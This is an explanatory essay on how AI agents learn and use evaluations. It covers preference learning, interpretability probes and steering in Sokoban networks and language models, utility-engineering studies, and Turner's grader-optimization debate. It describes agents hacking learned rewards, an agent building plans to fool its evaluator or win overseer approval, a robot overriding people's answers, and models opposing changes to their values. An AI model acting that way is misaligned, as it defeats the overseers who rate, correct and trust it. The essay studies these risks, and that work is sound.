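People judge a clip partly by what they think will happen next, but the formula assumes they judge only what happens in the clip. Marklund and colleagues give the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and choose them for her health. An assistant that assumes she likes the taste will cook more vegetables, while one that accounts for her health concern will look for healthier ice cream.

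The mistake can be as large as possible. Suppose a person compares two one-step clips of the kitchen robot that both start with the robot waiting. One ends with a half-cleared table and the other with the robot still waiting. The starting state is the same, so it can't explain the choice. The person picks the half-cleared table because one more step would clear it, but the method treats the half-cleared table as rewarding in itself.

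Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, covering enough pairs to connect all the states, the learned reward is exactly the value function plus a constant. The proof assumes that people's choices follow the true value function. In the kitchen example, the half-cleared table gets 97.1 points and the clear table 99.0. Stopping halfway then earns 97.1 per step and finishing only 1.9. Any prize above about 1.01 leads to the same result. Longer clips contain more of the actual reward, so the method learns a mixture of reward and value, and the earlier example showed that even a little value in such a mixture can cause problems.

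Borja Ibarz and colleagues observed something like this in 2018, when they trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, it moved back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. Sometimes it jumped and missed, which suggests that the learned reward also made a separate error and gave credit for near catches.

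Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that treats obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to resist washing their hands for one minute, then gradually for longer. If the AI learns from therapists' choices that one minute of resistance is good, it could keep asking for one minute forever, because a cured patient would leave and the rewards would stop. The company behind the AI could fix this once it noticed, but the AI might then get stuck at another intermediate step.

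Marklund and Van Roy proposed a different formula in 2024, which scores each clip by its rewards plus the value of its final state. Their method learns the reward function and the value function together, so it can account for someone choosing a half-cleared table because of what comes next. It still assumes that people's choices follow the new formula, and a small remaining error could be enough to cause problems.

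Van Roy describes further difficulties. People may think about the situation in terms that the agent's state doesn't include, so the agent has to learn what they are judging as well as how they judge it. Comparing long clips also takes a lot of effort. An AI could make the choice and give a short reason for a person to approve, or two AIs could debate which clip is better. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write down principles and an AI judges how well the behaviour follows them. All three methods save effort by letting an AI do some of the judging, so they depend on how good its judgement is.

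### An agent that is unsure of its goal

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food and his daughter turned to gold too. Van Roy remarks that the story could have ended well if the genie had been unsure what the king wanted and had asked whether the wish included food. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines that are similarly unsure what people want. The machines would treat people's choices and answers as evidence of what those people want, as in direct learning. Russell developed a version of this idea with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan in 2016.

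The kitchen robot shows why such an agent has reason to ask. As in the example of Dewey's second agent, the robot doesn't know whether broken cups matter. The hurried plan is worth 7.65 if they do and 9.0 if they don't, while the careful plan is worth 8.1 either way. The robot gives probability p to cups mattering.

| Probability that cups matter | Best plan without asking | Expected score without asking | Expected score after asking |
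|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hurried | 8.87 | 8.91 |
| 50% | Hurried | 8.33 | 8.55 |
| 67% | Either | 8.10 | 8.40 |
| 99% | Careful | 8.10 | 8.11 |

Asking never lowers the expected score if it carries no penalty and the answer is reliable, because the robot can then choose the better plan. The benefit is greatest when the robot is undecided and almost disappears when it is nearly certain. If interrupting dinner lowers the score by 0.1 points, the robot should ask only when p is between about 22% and 89%. An agent can have the same reason to let people switch it off, if it believes they would do so only when its plan was bad.

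That belief can change what the robot does. Suppose p is 50% and the household answers correctly only 60% of the time. Following its answer would give an expected score of 8.28, less than the 8.33 from simply hurrying, so the robot would ignore the answer. The answers are worth following only if they are right more than two-thirds of the time. An agent that thinks people often misjudge their own interests could therefore override them while trying to help.

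The robot's list of possible goals also has to include the right one. Suppose a baby is asleep next door and the household cares mostly about noise, but neither of the robot's two candidate goals mentions noise. The robot can ask about cups, get an honest answer and become certain that one of the two goals is right. It will then have no reason to ask anything else, and it may still wake the baby.

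## Whether trained networks form evaluations nobody built in

Many current agents are language models that read a situation and write the next action without a separate evaluator. A critic may have helped to train them, as in WM-PPO, but they don't use it to choose actions after training. Such a model could still have learned to evaluate outcomes internally, because training reinforces any computation that leads to good actions. The designers wouldn't have written that evaluation, so they would have to find it inside the network before they could check it.

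### What would count as evidence

Three claims are easy to confuse: that a model's stated preferences are consistent, that a quantity inside the model predicts success or desirability, and that this quantity drives the model's decisions. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

A utility function can fit an agent's choices perfectly even if the agent evaluates nothing, as with the robot that only spins in circles. Similarly, information inside a network can predict success without being an evaluation. The kitchen robot's network might keep count of the dishes on the table so that the arm can avoid them. The count would predict success well even if the robot didn't use it to choose between plans. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the count and see whether the robot chooses differently.

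If altering a signal inside the robot's network changes its choice, that doesn't show the signal is an evaluation either. Overwriting the motor command also changes what the robot does, and a motor command isn't an evaluation. An internal evaluation should therefore track how good an option is, and altering the evaluation should change the choice.

Researchers look for such quantities in a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A **linear probe** is a weighted sum of the activations x, w·x + b, with weights w trained to predict something of interest. **Steering** means adding a chosen pattern, often the probe's weights, to the activations while the network runs.

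### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network called DRC that learned the game by reinforcement learning. DRC has no explicit world model and no built-in search, but it runs several rounds of computation before each move.

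*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that six extra "thinking" steps let a DRC network solve 6.9% of levels that it otherwise failed, though it failed 2.2% that it otherwise solved. This improvement could be a sign of planning or of complicated rules of thumb.

Bush and colleagues count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by the plans when it acts. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict whether the network would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the player's own steps. Each probe read only the 32 activations at its square and had 160 parameters, so it had little capacity to work out a plan by itself. Probes that read the board directly did far worse. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and the routes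 became more accurate when the network had extra time.

The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. To steer it onto the long route, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the long route's first move to the square where that route starts. An intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route.

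| Layer changed | Player's route, probe patterns | Player's route, random patterns | Box's route, probe patterns | Box's route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These interventions edit the plan itself. They are good evidence that the network acts on its plans, but they don't show that it compares plans by quality. Bush and colleagues support that comparison only with examples, in which the network starts to form an obvious route, abandons it because it is blocked, and switches to a longer one.

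Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a mechanism that could explain such changes. Some groups of activations form a map of the board, where, for example, a high number on a square means "push the box right from here". The network extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a route and erase it. If two routes compete for the same box, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

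Taufeeque and colleagues compare these numbers to Q-values because the numbers spread the effects of targets and obstacles along a route and help determine the next move. However, they don't match the reward used in training. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, so a route ten steps longer should score 1 point less, but the numbers don't reflect length at all. The network usually picks the shorter route because it extends all routes at about the same speed, so the shorter one connects first. Knowing this, the researchers could make it take the longer of two routes.

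The network has a value output, which its designers included for training. Taufeeque and colleagues think the network probably computes this value by counting the active squares in its planned routes. If so, it derives the value from its plan instead of using the value to choose the plan.

It is therefore reasonable to say that the network learned an evaluation, if this competition between routes counts as one. The plans are also incomplete. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* notes that the predicted box directions leave out the order in which to move the boxes. In one level, the network kept putting a box on a target, removing it, and putting another box in its place.

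### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers can test language models more directly by asking them what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would count as indifferent.

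They then fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one question to the next around an average μ, with standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the model chooses x about 76% of the time.

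The fit became more accurate as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes violated transitivity. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as expected utility requires. In scenarios with intermediate stages, larger models' utilities for those stages came closer to a value function computed from some reward at the end. This pattern disappeared when the researchers gave the scenarios unrealistic probabilities.

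Some of the preferences were disturbing. OpenAI's GPT-4o weighted one Japanese life the same as roughly ten American ones, and ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, but also less favourable to coercive power.

Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged "in a meaningful sense". Their evidence is strongest for the consistency of the models' preferences. Linear probes could also predict the utilities from large models' activations, but this doesn't establish that the models use them. On free-text questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, which suggests that the preferences extend beyond the A-or-B format.

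The researchers also changed a small model's preferences by training it on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They trained the model's answers directly, so the experiment doesn't isolate an internal score that produces them.

### When the wording or the task changes

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested models on surveys of cultural values and found that superficial changes, such as reversing the order of the answer scale, could alter the results. The overall change often exceeded one standard deviation among people. The forced choices in *Utility Engineering* were more robust, remaining coherent after translation into seven languages, rephrasing and the addition of unrelated text.

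Those checks all kept the model's task the same. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no context. Across 50 outcomes, the broad order of categories stayed the same, but exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region equal one in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47.

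Exchange rates are fragile because of how researchers calculate them. Mazeika and colleagues fit the utility of N lives with a curve of the form

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their values of b. When a is 1, a difference of 2.3 means that ten lives in one country are valued the same as one in the other. Increasing the difference by only 0.9 multiplies the rate by about 2.5, but it can leave the ranking unchanged.

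Trhlik and colleagues also asked the models to compare countries on qualities such as culture and "vibes". All five favoured the Global South more when writing a video script and the Global North more when they had no context. Asking without context is therefore one setting among several, and its results may not hold in the others.

An exchange rate measured in a questionnaire doesn't reliably predict a model's choices at work. The model's preferences could still be stable, since people also write differently for different audiences without changing their values.

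### Preferences that don't motivate better work

A consistent preference might also have no effect on how hard a model works. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first repeated the forced-choice test on seven newer models. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was judged best. Three other language models, which were not told what the prompts had promised, compared the texts in pairs.

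| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks highly, against one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause as the prize, against no prize | 40.5% |

The first result is statistically indistinguishable from chance, which is 50%. The appeal to effort shows that the models could do better work. They didn't ignore prizes entirely, since their work got worse when success would fund something harmful. But Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that the models had probably been trained to oppose, so this effect may come from that training rather than from the fitted utilities.

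The experiment doesn't rule out that a model's preferences influence its other decisions. A model might prefer one outcome to another but have learned to write a good essay whatever the prize. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which a model's measured preferences matched its advice about donations and its pattern of refusals, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

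### An internal estimate of success

Experiments on activations can test whether an internal quantity affects decisions. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for an estimate of success in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model. They used 300 artificial conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. Once the assistant has worked out the rule, its chance of success rises at the point in the paragraph where it satisfies the rule. They subtracted the average activations before that point from the average after it, and called the resulting direction the value axis.

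The axis also worked on other tasks. On competition mathematics problems, Qwen's activations lay further along the axis when the model judged its answer correct, and moved back just before the model changed its approach. Steering towards high value made Qwen more likely to say that an unfinished solution would succeed and less likely to change course. Steering the other way had the opposite effects. Position along the axis therefore influences one kind of decision, whether to carry on or try something else.

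The axis doesn't seem to determine which option Qwen picks. When the researchers raised the value of an option in the user's message, Qwen didn't pick it more often. Jiang and colleagues interpret the axis as the model's confidence in its own current course, which makes it closer to a value function than to a general score of desirability.

The estimate can also be wrong for odd reasons. The researchers trained copies of Qwen to pick a certain word from lists, and using that word then moved the activations towards high value. When the researchers asked these copies to use the word in function and variable names, the copies wrote fewer comments in their code, as they also did under steering towards high value. The word apparently made them more confident in their code, though it had nothing to do with the code's quality.

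*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports related evidence from individual activations, which it calls "value neurons". Probes on these predicted success better on average than the models' stated confidence. The probes may need retraining after the model's policy changes substantially, as we would expect of a value estimate.

### A preference that steering can reverse

The best test of an internal score for desirability comes from *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers offered two open-weight models pairs of tasks, recorded which task each model chose to do, and fitted utilities to the choices as in *Utility Engineering*. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from each model's activations. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B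 and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

If a model happens to like mathematics, for example, such a probe might only detect the subject of a task. For comparison, the researchers trained a second probe on a separate network that encodes the content of text, and it predicted the utilities less well. Under Gemma's ordinary persona, the first probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones on the same topics, but when the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character, it scored them 1.15 points above. The text-based probe still scored the harmful tasks lower. The first probe's score therefore changed with the character's preferences even though the tasks were the same.

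To test whether the score affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. At the strongest settings, Gemma's probability of choosing the first task was about 1% or about 99%, depending on which task's activations received the addition. The change was at most 6% as large as the average activation. A random change of the same size had no effect.

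The same direction also controlled choices under six other personas, although the probe was trained only on the ordinary one. The direction could also make the evil persona's open-ended answers more evil. Gemma thus seems to use some of the same mechanisms for different sets of preferences, which is hard to reconcile with a single fixed utility function for the whole model.

Steering had no comparable effect on Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's. Qwen's different architecture may need another steering method, or the probe may have found a quantity that Qwen doesn't use to choose. The researchers also selected the range of steering strengths after seeing the results, partly to keep the answers coherent, so the 99% figure may overstate the effect on Gemma. They found several unrelated directions that predict preferences, so this one may not be the only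 internal score.

Even in Gemma, the score applies to a task as the prompt describes it. The experiment doesn't test whether Gemma predicts what would follow from each task and scores that prediction, as a planning agent would. In the Sokoban network, by contrast, researchers can read the predicted routes but have weaker evidence of how the network rates them.

In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) tested whether an internal signal of good or bad can affect a later choice. They steered models towards a positive or negative pattern while the models processed one of two meaningless "zones", then switched the steering off and let them choose a zone. Across seven open-weight models, the earlier pattern influenced the choice even when all the visible text was identical, because the models keep intermediate results from earlier text. Stronger steering had a larger effect.

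The dependence was almost absent in a base model, which had only learned to predict text. It appeared during direct preference optimisation, a training method that makes preferred answers more likely than rejected ones. Ordinary training can therefore make a model's choices depend on an internal signal without anyone designing it to. But the researchers supplied the signal themselves, so we can't learn from the experiment how often models produce such signals in normal use.

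## Whether an agent should aim at high evaluations

Changing Gemma's internal score changed its choices, but this doesn't mean that Gemma aims for a high score. People choose food partly by its smell, but few have pleasant smells as their main goal. Alex Turner based a series of essays on this distinction, including *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (Turner, 2022). He accepts agents that use evaluations to make decisions, but objects to agents that aim for high evaluations.

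### Turner's argument

Turner considers a design with two parts. An actor proposes plans, and a grader, which is his word for an evaluator, rates them. If the designers want diamonds, the grader might estimate how many diamonds each plan would produce. The designers then train the actor to look for the plan with the highest rating. Turner calls this **grader-optimization** when the rating is the main or only thing the actor tries to increase. His argument against it has four premises:

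- An actor that wants to find highly rated plans is aligned to the ratings. It wants diamonds only if they raise the ratings.
- Among all possible plans, there are some that the grader rates highly by mistake.
- The actor has a reason to look for those plans, because an undeserved high rating serves its aim as well as a deserved one.
- No grader that people can train will be secure against an actor of comparable ability.

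If all of this is true, a sufficiently capable actor will choose a plan that fools the grader over a plan that makes diamonds.

Mistakes by the grader are hard to rule out because there are so many plans. With ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans. If the grader badly overrated only one plan in a trillion, it would still overrate 100 million of them.

Turner describes how several graders could fail. One grader simulates people who spend 5,000 years thinking about a plan and then write down a number. A long enough plan might contain something that impairs their judgement and makes them write down a huge number. Another grader counts the diamonds that will exist 100 years from now, so it would give a high score to a plan whose diamonds exist only at that moment. A grader with a learned, human-like concept of diamond might give higher scores to objects that trigger the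 concept more strongly than any real diamond does.

An agent that suffers from the optimizer's curse picks overrated plans by accident, while Turner's actor can study how the grader works and construct a plan to exploit it. Turner grants that checking an honest plan may be easier than producing one, as people often say, but he argues that this doesn't hold for plans designed to fool the checker. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These figures are his personal judgement, not measurements.

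Turner also argues that the design fails even for simple goals. Planting flowers is much easier to describe than human values, yet a capable actor could still fool a grader that evaluates flower-planting. The complexity of human values therefore can't be the whole problem. Turner blames a design in which the actor tries to fool the grader and the grader has to resist.

### The two children

In Turner's main thought experiment, a mother wants her son to work hard and behave well at school. She can choose between two ways of changing what he cares about. "Evaluation-child" wants to do whatever his mother would rate as hard work and good behaviour, while "value-child" wants to work hard and behave well.

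Evaluation-child plans with a mental model of his mother, which imagines the results of each plan and gives it a rating. The model has flaws. For example, his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so it slightly overrates plans that keep him near the teacher. Here are three of his possible plans, with invented hours of work:

| Plan for the day | Rating from his model of his mother | Hours of work |
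|---|---|---|
| Study in every lesson | 8 | 5 |
| Study less and stay near the gym teacher | 9 | 3 |
| Draw strange symbols on a blackboard and tilt his head by 63 degrees | 10 million | 0 |

While he is young, he thinks only of studying, and the two children behave alike. As he learns more about his mother, he discovers the advantage of staying near the gym teacher. If he ever becomes superintelligent, he may work out that the symbols and the tilted head make the model return an absurdly high number. Value-child has no reason to try either plan, because both involve less work.

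Turner also describes how value-child might think. On his way into school, the child hears his friends discussing a video game. He predicts that the conversation will leave him daydreaming in his maths class, so he finds an excuse to leave. He evaluates what would happen if he stayed, but his aim is to pay attention in class, and he doesn't care whether his plan gets a good rating.

### What Turner doesn't object to

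Turner objects to what the trained agent aims at, so the argument doesn't apply to rewards given in training. If engineers reward an agent whenever it touches a diamond, the rewards strengthen whatever computations led it there. The trained agent may still never think about rewards or the people who give them.

The problem also doesn't depend on physical tampering. The rating could be the one Albert Einstein would give a plan after thinking about it for a while. Nobody can tamper with Einstein now, but an agent could still look for a plan that would have fooled him. So scoring imagined futures with today's scorer doesn't solve the problem, though it removes the direct benefit of altering the scorer. Evaluation-child already applies his present model of his mother to each imagined plan and has no wish to change the model.

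Planning and comparing a few plans are also acceptable. Turner might think of five ways to spend a day with his brother and choose the one that sounds most fun. He would be a grader-optimizer only if his goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun.

Some searches over all plans are also harmless. A commenter suggested a rule that gives 1 point for sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exact way, and 0 for everything else. The search finds that plan and nothing goes wrong. Turner agreed that his argument doesn't cover such cases. His argument concerns goals that designers want an agent to achieve in ways they couldn't have specified themselves.

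### Values that guide the search

As an alternative, Turner's essay proposes agents with values of a particular kind. By a value, he means an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations, and he also calls it a **shard**. Someone who values candy might have thousands of small rules, such as

if hunger is above 50, sugar level is below 6 and candy is obtainable, make getting candy a subgoal

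Another rule might make a hungry person salivate when they hear the word "candy". Someone without that rule would still value candy, and two people with quite different rules could both value it. This is why Turner thinks values don't have to be robust. A small gap in an evaluator is dangerous if an actor is searching for gaps, but no part of this person is searching for inputs that exploit the candy rules.

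The rules influence what the person does next, but they don't have to score every possible plan. If you searched for whatever made the rules respond most strongly, you would probably find something other than candy, even if the person really loved candy.

Values also influence what the agent thinks about. Suppose an agent values diamonds and can predict where its own thoughts will lead. It could work on a better method for making diamonds, or it could imagine in detail a superintelligence that would persuade it to adopt a worthless plan. It predicts that imagining the superintelligence would lead to fewer diamonds, so it doesn't start. An agent that aimed at high evaluations would have an incentive to imagine the superintelligence, because it would then rate the worthless plan highly.

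Turner gives a rough program for such an agent. The agent starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, and predicts the consequences of each. It accepts the first change that its diamond shard rates above the current plan, then repeats the process. To create the shard, Turner suggests fine-tuning a pretrained model with rewards for collecting diamonds, though he says this approach has open questions.

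Such an agent can still fool itself. One commenter imagined value-child reading about brain surgery and asking a friend to operate on him so that he would work harder. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said that value-child wouldn't be looking for such mistakes. One shard can also influence another by distorting how the agent sees a plan. For example, a desire for luxury might lead the agent to see buying a golden laptop as good for the economy, so that its desire to help people would support the purchase.

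### The designs he rules out

Turner recommends giving up every design in which the agent's aim is a high output from a grader. He includes:

- Approval-directed agents, which choose the actions they expect an overseer to approve of most, if they have a rich set of actions. A choice among a few buttons leaves little room for deception, but an action that can be three paragraphs of English leaves plenty.
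- Approval-based amplification, where an overseer's judgement is strengthened with outside help, if the trained agent's final aim is the overseer's rating.
- Indirect normativity, which defines a goal through an idealised judge, if the agent searches for plans that the judge would rate highly. The judge could be a simulation of a wiser humanity.
- Agents that search for plans after which a truthful reporter would say that the diamond is still in the vault.

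He also rejects searching all possible plans for the one with the highest utility, because this would expose every flaw in the utility function.

He doesn't think a smarter evaluator would be enough, because the actor would still be trying to fool it. He also doubts that penalising the actor for thinking about the evaluator's flaws would work, since the check for such thoughts could itself be flawed. For quantilizers, he asks what base distribution would mostly yield plans that make real diamonds.

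Turner would accept an AI that worked out which program a wise and altruistic group of designers would recommend, ran it, and then shut down. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety and decision theory, pointed out that an idealised judge could achieve the same result by rating "run this program, then shut down" 1 and everything else 0. Turner agreed that this would be safe if the judge only had to compare text. But he thought the judge would probably have to understand what the plan's code did, which would give the actor a chance to fool it.

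### Values can miss their target too

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed that good values would remove the danger, but asked how designers would give an agent those values. They might instead produce an "almost-value-child", who values difficult work and takes ever harder courses while his grades fall. Designers might reward an agent after mistaking a picture of diamonds for real ones, and the agent could then learn to value pictures. Or they might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and it might later fill the universe with clear quartz.

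The candy example doesn't resolve this, because removing one rule from thousands leaves the target unchanged, whereas valuing quartz means having a different target. Turner thinks values do the optimising, and Shah replies that this is why wrong values are dangerous.

Shah also doubts that considering only a few plans makes an agent safe. Suppose one plan in a million achieves a difficult goal. Three random plans would include a successful one about three times in a million. So if an agent reliably succeeds after considering three plans, its plan generator must have already excluded almost all the bad ones. Limiting the number of plans moves the selection into the generator, where it could favour the wrong thing. TD-MPC2's policy network, for instance, suggests actions that its value network already rates highly. The generated plans could be safer for other reasons, such as resembling plans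 people have tried. But Shah expects we will eventually want plans that nobody has tried.

Charles Foster, another participant in the discussion, separates the question of how the agent should think from the question of how to train an agent to think that way. Training can fail with either design, but an agent that aims at high ratings has an incentive to fool its evaluator even when training gives it exactly the aim its designers chose.

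Shah considers this comparison uneven, because it gives one agent the right values and the other a flawed evaluator. If everything went to plan, the evaluator would be good enough that the agent couldn't exploit it. He adds that the evaluator only has to be free of errors that this agent could find.

An evaluator has to remain reliable for every plan the agent considers after deployment, while a value could in principle be right from the end of training. But Shah doesn't think the value would obviously stay right as the agent became smarter. He expects that if people could edit their own brains, several would carelessly destroy themselves. An agent that values diamonds would need similar care, and Shah sees no reason why training care into an agent's values should be easier than training it into an evaluator.

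An evaluator also has the advantage of letting designers leave some questions open. Training an agent to value diamonds settles in advance whether diamonds or sapphires are better, but an overseer who isn't sure can give the highest rating to a plan that helps answer the question.

### Who decides what counts as deception

Steven Byrnes objects that Turner's agent protects its values only as it understands them. Suppose a designer wants diamonds and trains an AI to value them, but the AI's concept of a diamond includes some cheap material that the designer would reject. The AI fills warehouses with this material. The designer thinks the AI has exploited an error, but the AI thinks it has found a clever way to make diamonds, so it has no reason to avoid the plan.

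Shah describes a subtler case, in which an agent with fleets of diamond factories finds a process that uses slightly less energy but leaves impurities in the product. At that scale even a 0.001% saving is large, so the agent has a strong incentive to look closely at where its concept of a diamond ends. Foster expects it to be careful, because an agent that values diamonds doesn't want to end up making something else. He guesses, with low confidence, that it would accept about the same impurities as it did when it first learned the concept.

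Byrnes also thinks the objection may apply only to simple evaluators that never change, consider only consequences and must judge an enormous range of plans. An evaluator could compare each plan with a billion stored patterns, and losing a few of them would do no more harm than losing one candy rule. It could also mark down plans that seem suspicious. Shah would give the evaluator access to all the reasoning behind a plan and to the agent's training history. The evaluator could then reject any plan that would make the agent smarter but not the evaluator.

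These evaluators would be harder to fool, but nobody in the discussion shows that they would be secure. After talking with Byrnes, Turner attributed much of their disagreement to unclear writing. He added the definition that limits grader-optimization to agents whose main or only aim is the evaluator's output.

### The score of a plan and the score of its outcome

Foster splits the evaluator into a part that predicts what a plan would lead to and a part that scores the prediction. This gives two quantities that an agent could try to increase:

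score of the plan = expected utility of the outcome the agent predicts

score of the outcome = utility of what really happens

A grader-optimizer wants its plan to score highly, so it benefits from any mistake that makes a prediction too optimistic, but the same mistake harms an agent that wants a good outcome. On Foster's account, such an agent isn't a grader-optimizer, even if it constantly calculates expected utilities.

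No agent knows the real outcome in advance, so the difference affects its choice only if it can question its own scores. In the kitchen, the only positive reward is 10 points for a clear table, so no plan can be worth more than 10. Suppose the robot's value function mistakenly gives a score of 30 to stacking every dish in one tall tower, when the plan is really worth 2.

| Robot | What it does with the score of 30 | Choice |
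|---|---|---|
| Cannot question its scores | Accepts it | Tower |
| Wants a clear table and can question its scores | Recognises that it is impossible | Careful plan, worth 8.1 |
| Wants a high score and can question its scores | Recognises that it is impossible but still prefers it | Tower |

Shah made the same point about the first robot. An agent that has no way to question its evaluator can't deliberately avoid or seek out the evaluator's errors. It just picks the option with the highest score. TD-MPC2 plans this way, and it suffers from overestimation whichever aim we attribute to it.

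The robot that wants a clear table can also miss errors. It can reject a score of 30, but if the hurried plan scored 8.4 instead of 7.65, the wrong score would look plausible. Aiming at a clear table rather than a high score also doesn't protect against a specification error. If the reward function leaves out cups, the robot can break them even when it scores its plans correctly by that function.

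Dai asked whether the distinction still holds when an agent searches through many plans, using himself as the example. The more plans he considers, the more likely he is to find an unusually good one, but also one that he badly overrates. He can improve his search or his evaluation, but if he ends up comparing a vast number of plans, it may no longer make sense to deny that he is a grader-optimizer. Turner answered that the search would still serve Dai's other aims. If someone offered Dai the plan that he would rate highest, he might be curious about it, but he wouldn't want to carry it out just because he would rate it highest.

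The AI safety researcher Vivek Hebbar suggested explaining this caution by treating the agent as loyal to an ideal utility function, which its evaluator approximates. The agent can use the evaluator to rate the plan "search everything and take whatever I rate highest", predict that the search would find an error in the evaluator, and rate the plan low. Dai objected that he doesn't know what his own ideal utility function is. Foster's version avoids that difficulty by comparing how good a plan seems before and after it is carried out. For example, someone may expect to like coffee and then find it disgusting. But if the plan changes the agent's later judgement, a favourable opinion afterwards is weak evidence that the plan was good.

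### The trouble with the definition

Turner's program for value-child also gave Shah a reason to doubt the definition of a grader-optimizer. The program generates changes to a plan and keeps one that raises the output of its diamond shard. This looked to Shah like an ordinary planner optimising an evaluator, and he asked why it didn't count as a grader-optimizer.

Turner replied that a grader-optimizer would need a further shard that valued the diamond shard's output. Being rewarded for high ratings would also have taught it to think of plans such as "study how the grader works", whereas an agent rewarded for diamonds would learn to think about making diamonds. He conceded that he didn't have a good general definition of a grader-optimizer. Shah agreed that training history would affect which plans an agent generates, but pointed out that Turner hadn't mentioned that history in his argument.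 Shah still had no coherent concept that included approval-directed agents and excluded Turner's program.

A later comment by Byrnes comes closest to resolving this. He finds it almost tautological that an agent does what its own evaluator favours, just as people do what they feel motivated to do. But agents can have goals about different parts of their world models. One agent's goal may be about diamonds, while another's may be about getting a high output from its own evaluator, as a hedonist's goal is about his own feelings. Only the second agent has a reason to fool its evaluator. Turner found nothing in the comment to disagree with. The distinction is clear in principle, but to use it as a test, engineers would have to find an agent's goal inside its world model.

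Another commenter doubts that an agent would keep the scattered values Turner describes. For example, someone who fears spiders might consider spending a night in a haunted house to win a bet. A rule that responds only to the thought of spiders does nothing if the person never imagines any. But if the person knows about the fear, they can set "no spiders" as a condition before planning, and can infer that an abandoned house probably has spiders. The commenter expects a capable agent to work out what all its values are for, combine them into one utility function and pursue that. Any mistake in the combined function would then matter as much as a mistake in Turner's grader. Foster replied that people who start out with separate values, such as not killing, cheering people up and being a good friend, rarely abandon them for a single theory. The commenter thinks this is because most people don't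 take their theories very seriously, and that a superintelligence would take its theory seriously.

### Where the parties still differ

In the discussion under his essay, Turner estimated how difficult he and Shah would find each design. Both columns show his guesses.

| Task | Turner | Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Train an agent to aim at the chosen ratings | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Choose ratings that lead to good results | Extremely hard | Very hard |
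| Train an agent to have the chosen values | Moderate to hard | Hard |
| Choose values that lead to good results | Hard | Hard |

Even assuming these guesses, Shah would find ratings somewhat harder to get right than values. He thought it was unclear which design was more promising. Foster thought values were more promising on balance, but said this was far from obvious.

Turner's claim that an agent which wants high ratings is aligned to the ratings holds up in the discussion, partly because it is close to a definition, but it doesn't show that training with human approval would produce such an agent. Turner expected amplification and debate to produce agents with direct goals instead, such as making diamonds, and Shah thought this likely for most systems in the near to medium term. The argument therefore counts against wanting an agent to aim at approval, but not against using approval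 to train it. Shah values amplification and debate mainly for training, where they could help people notice that an agent is learning the wrong value.

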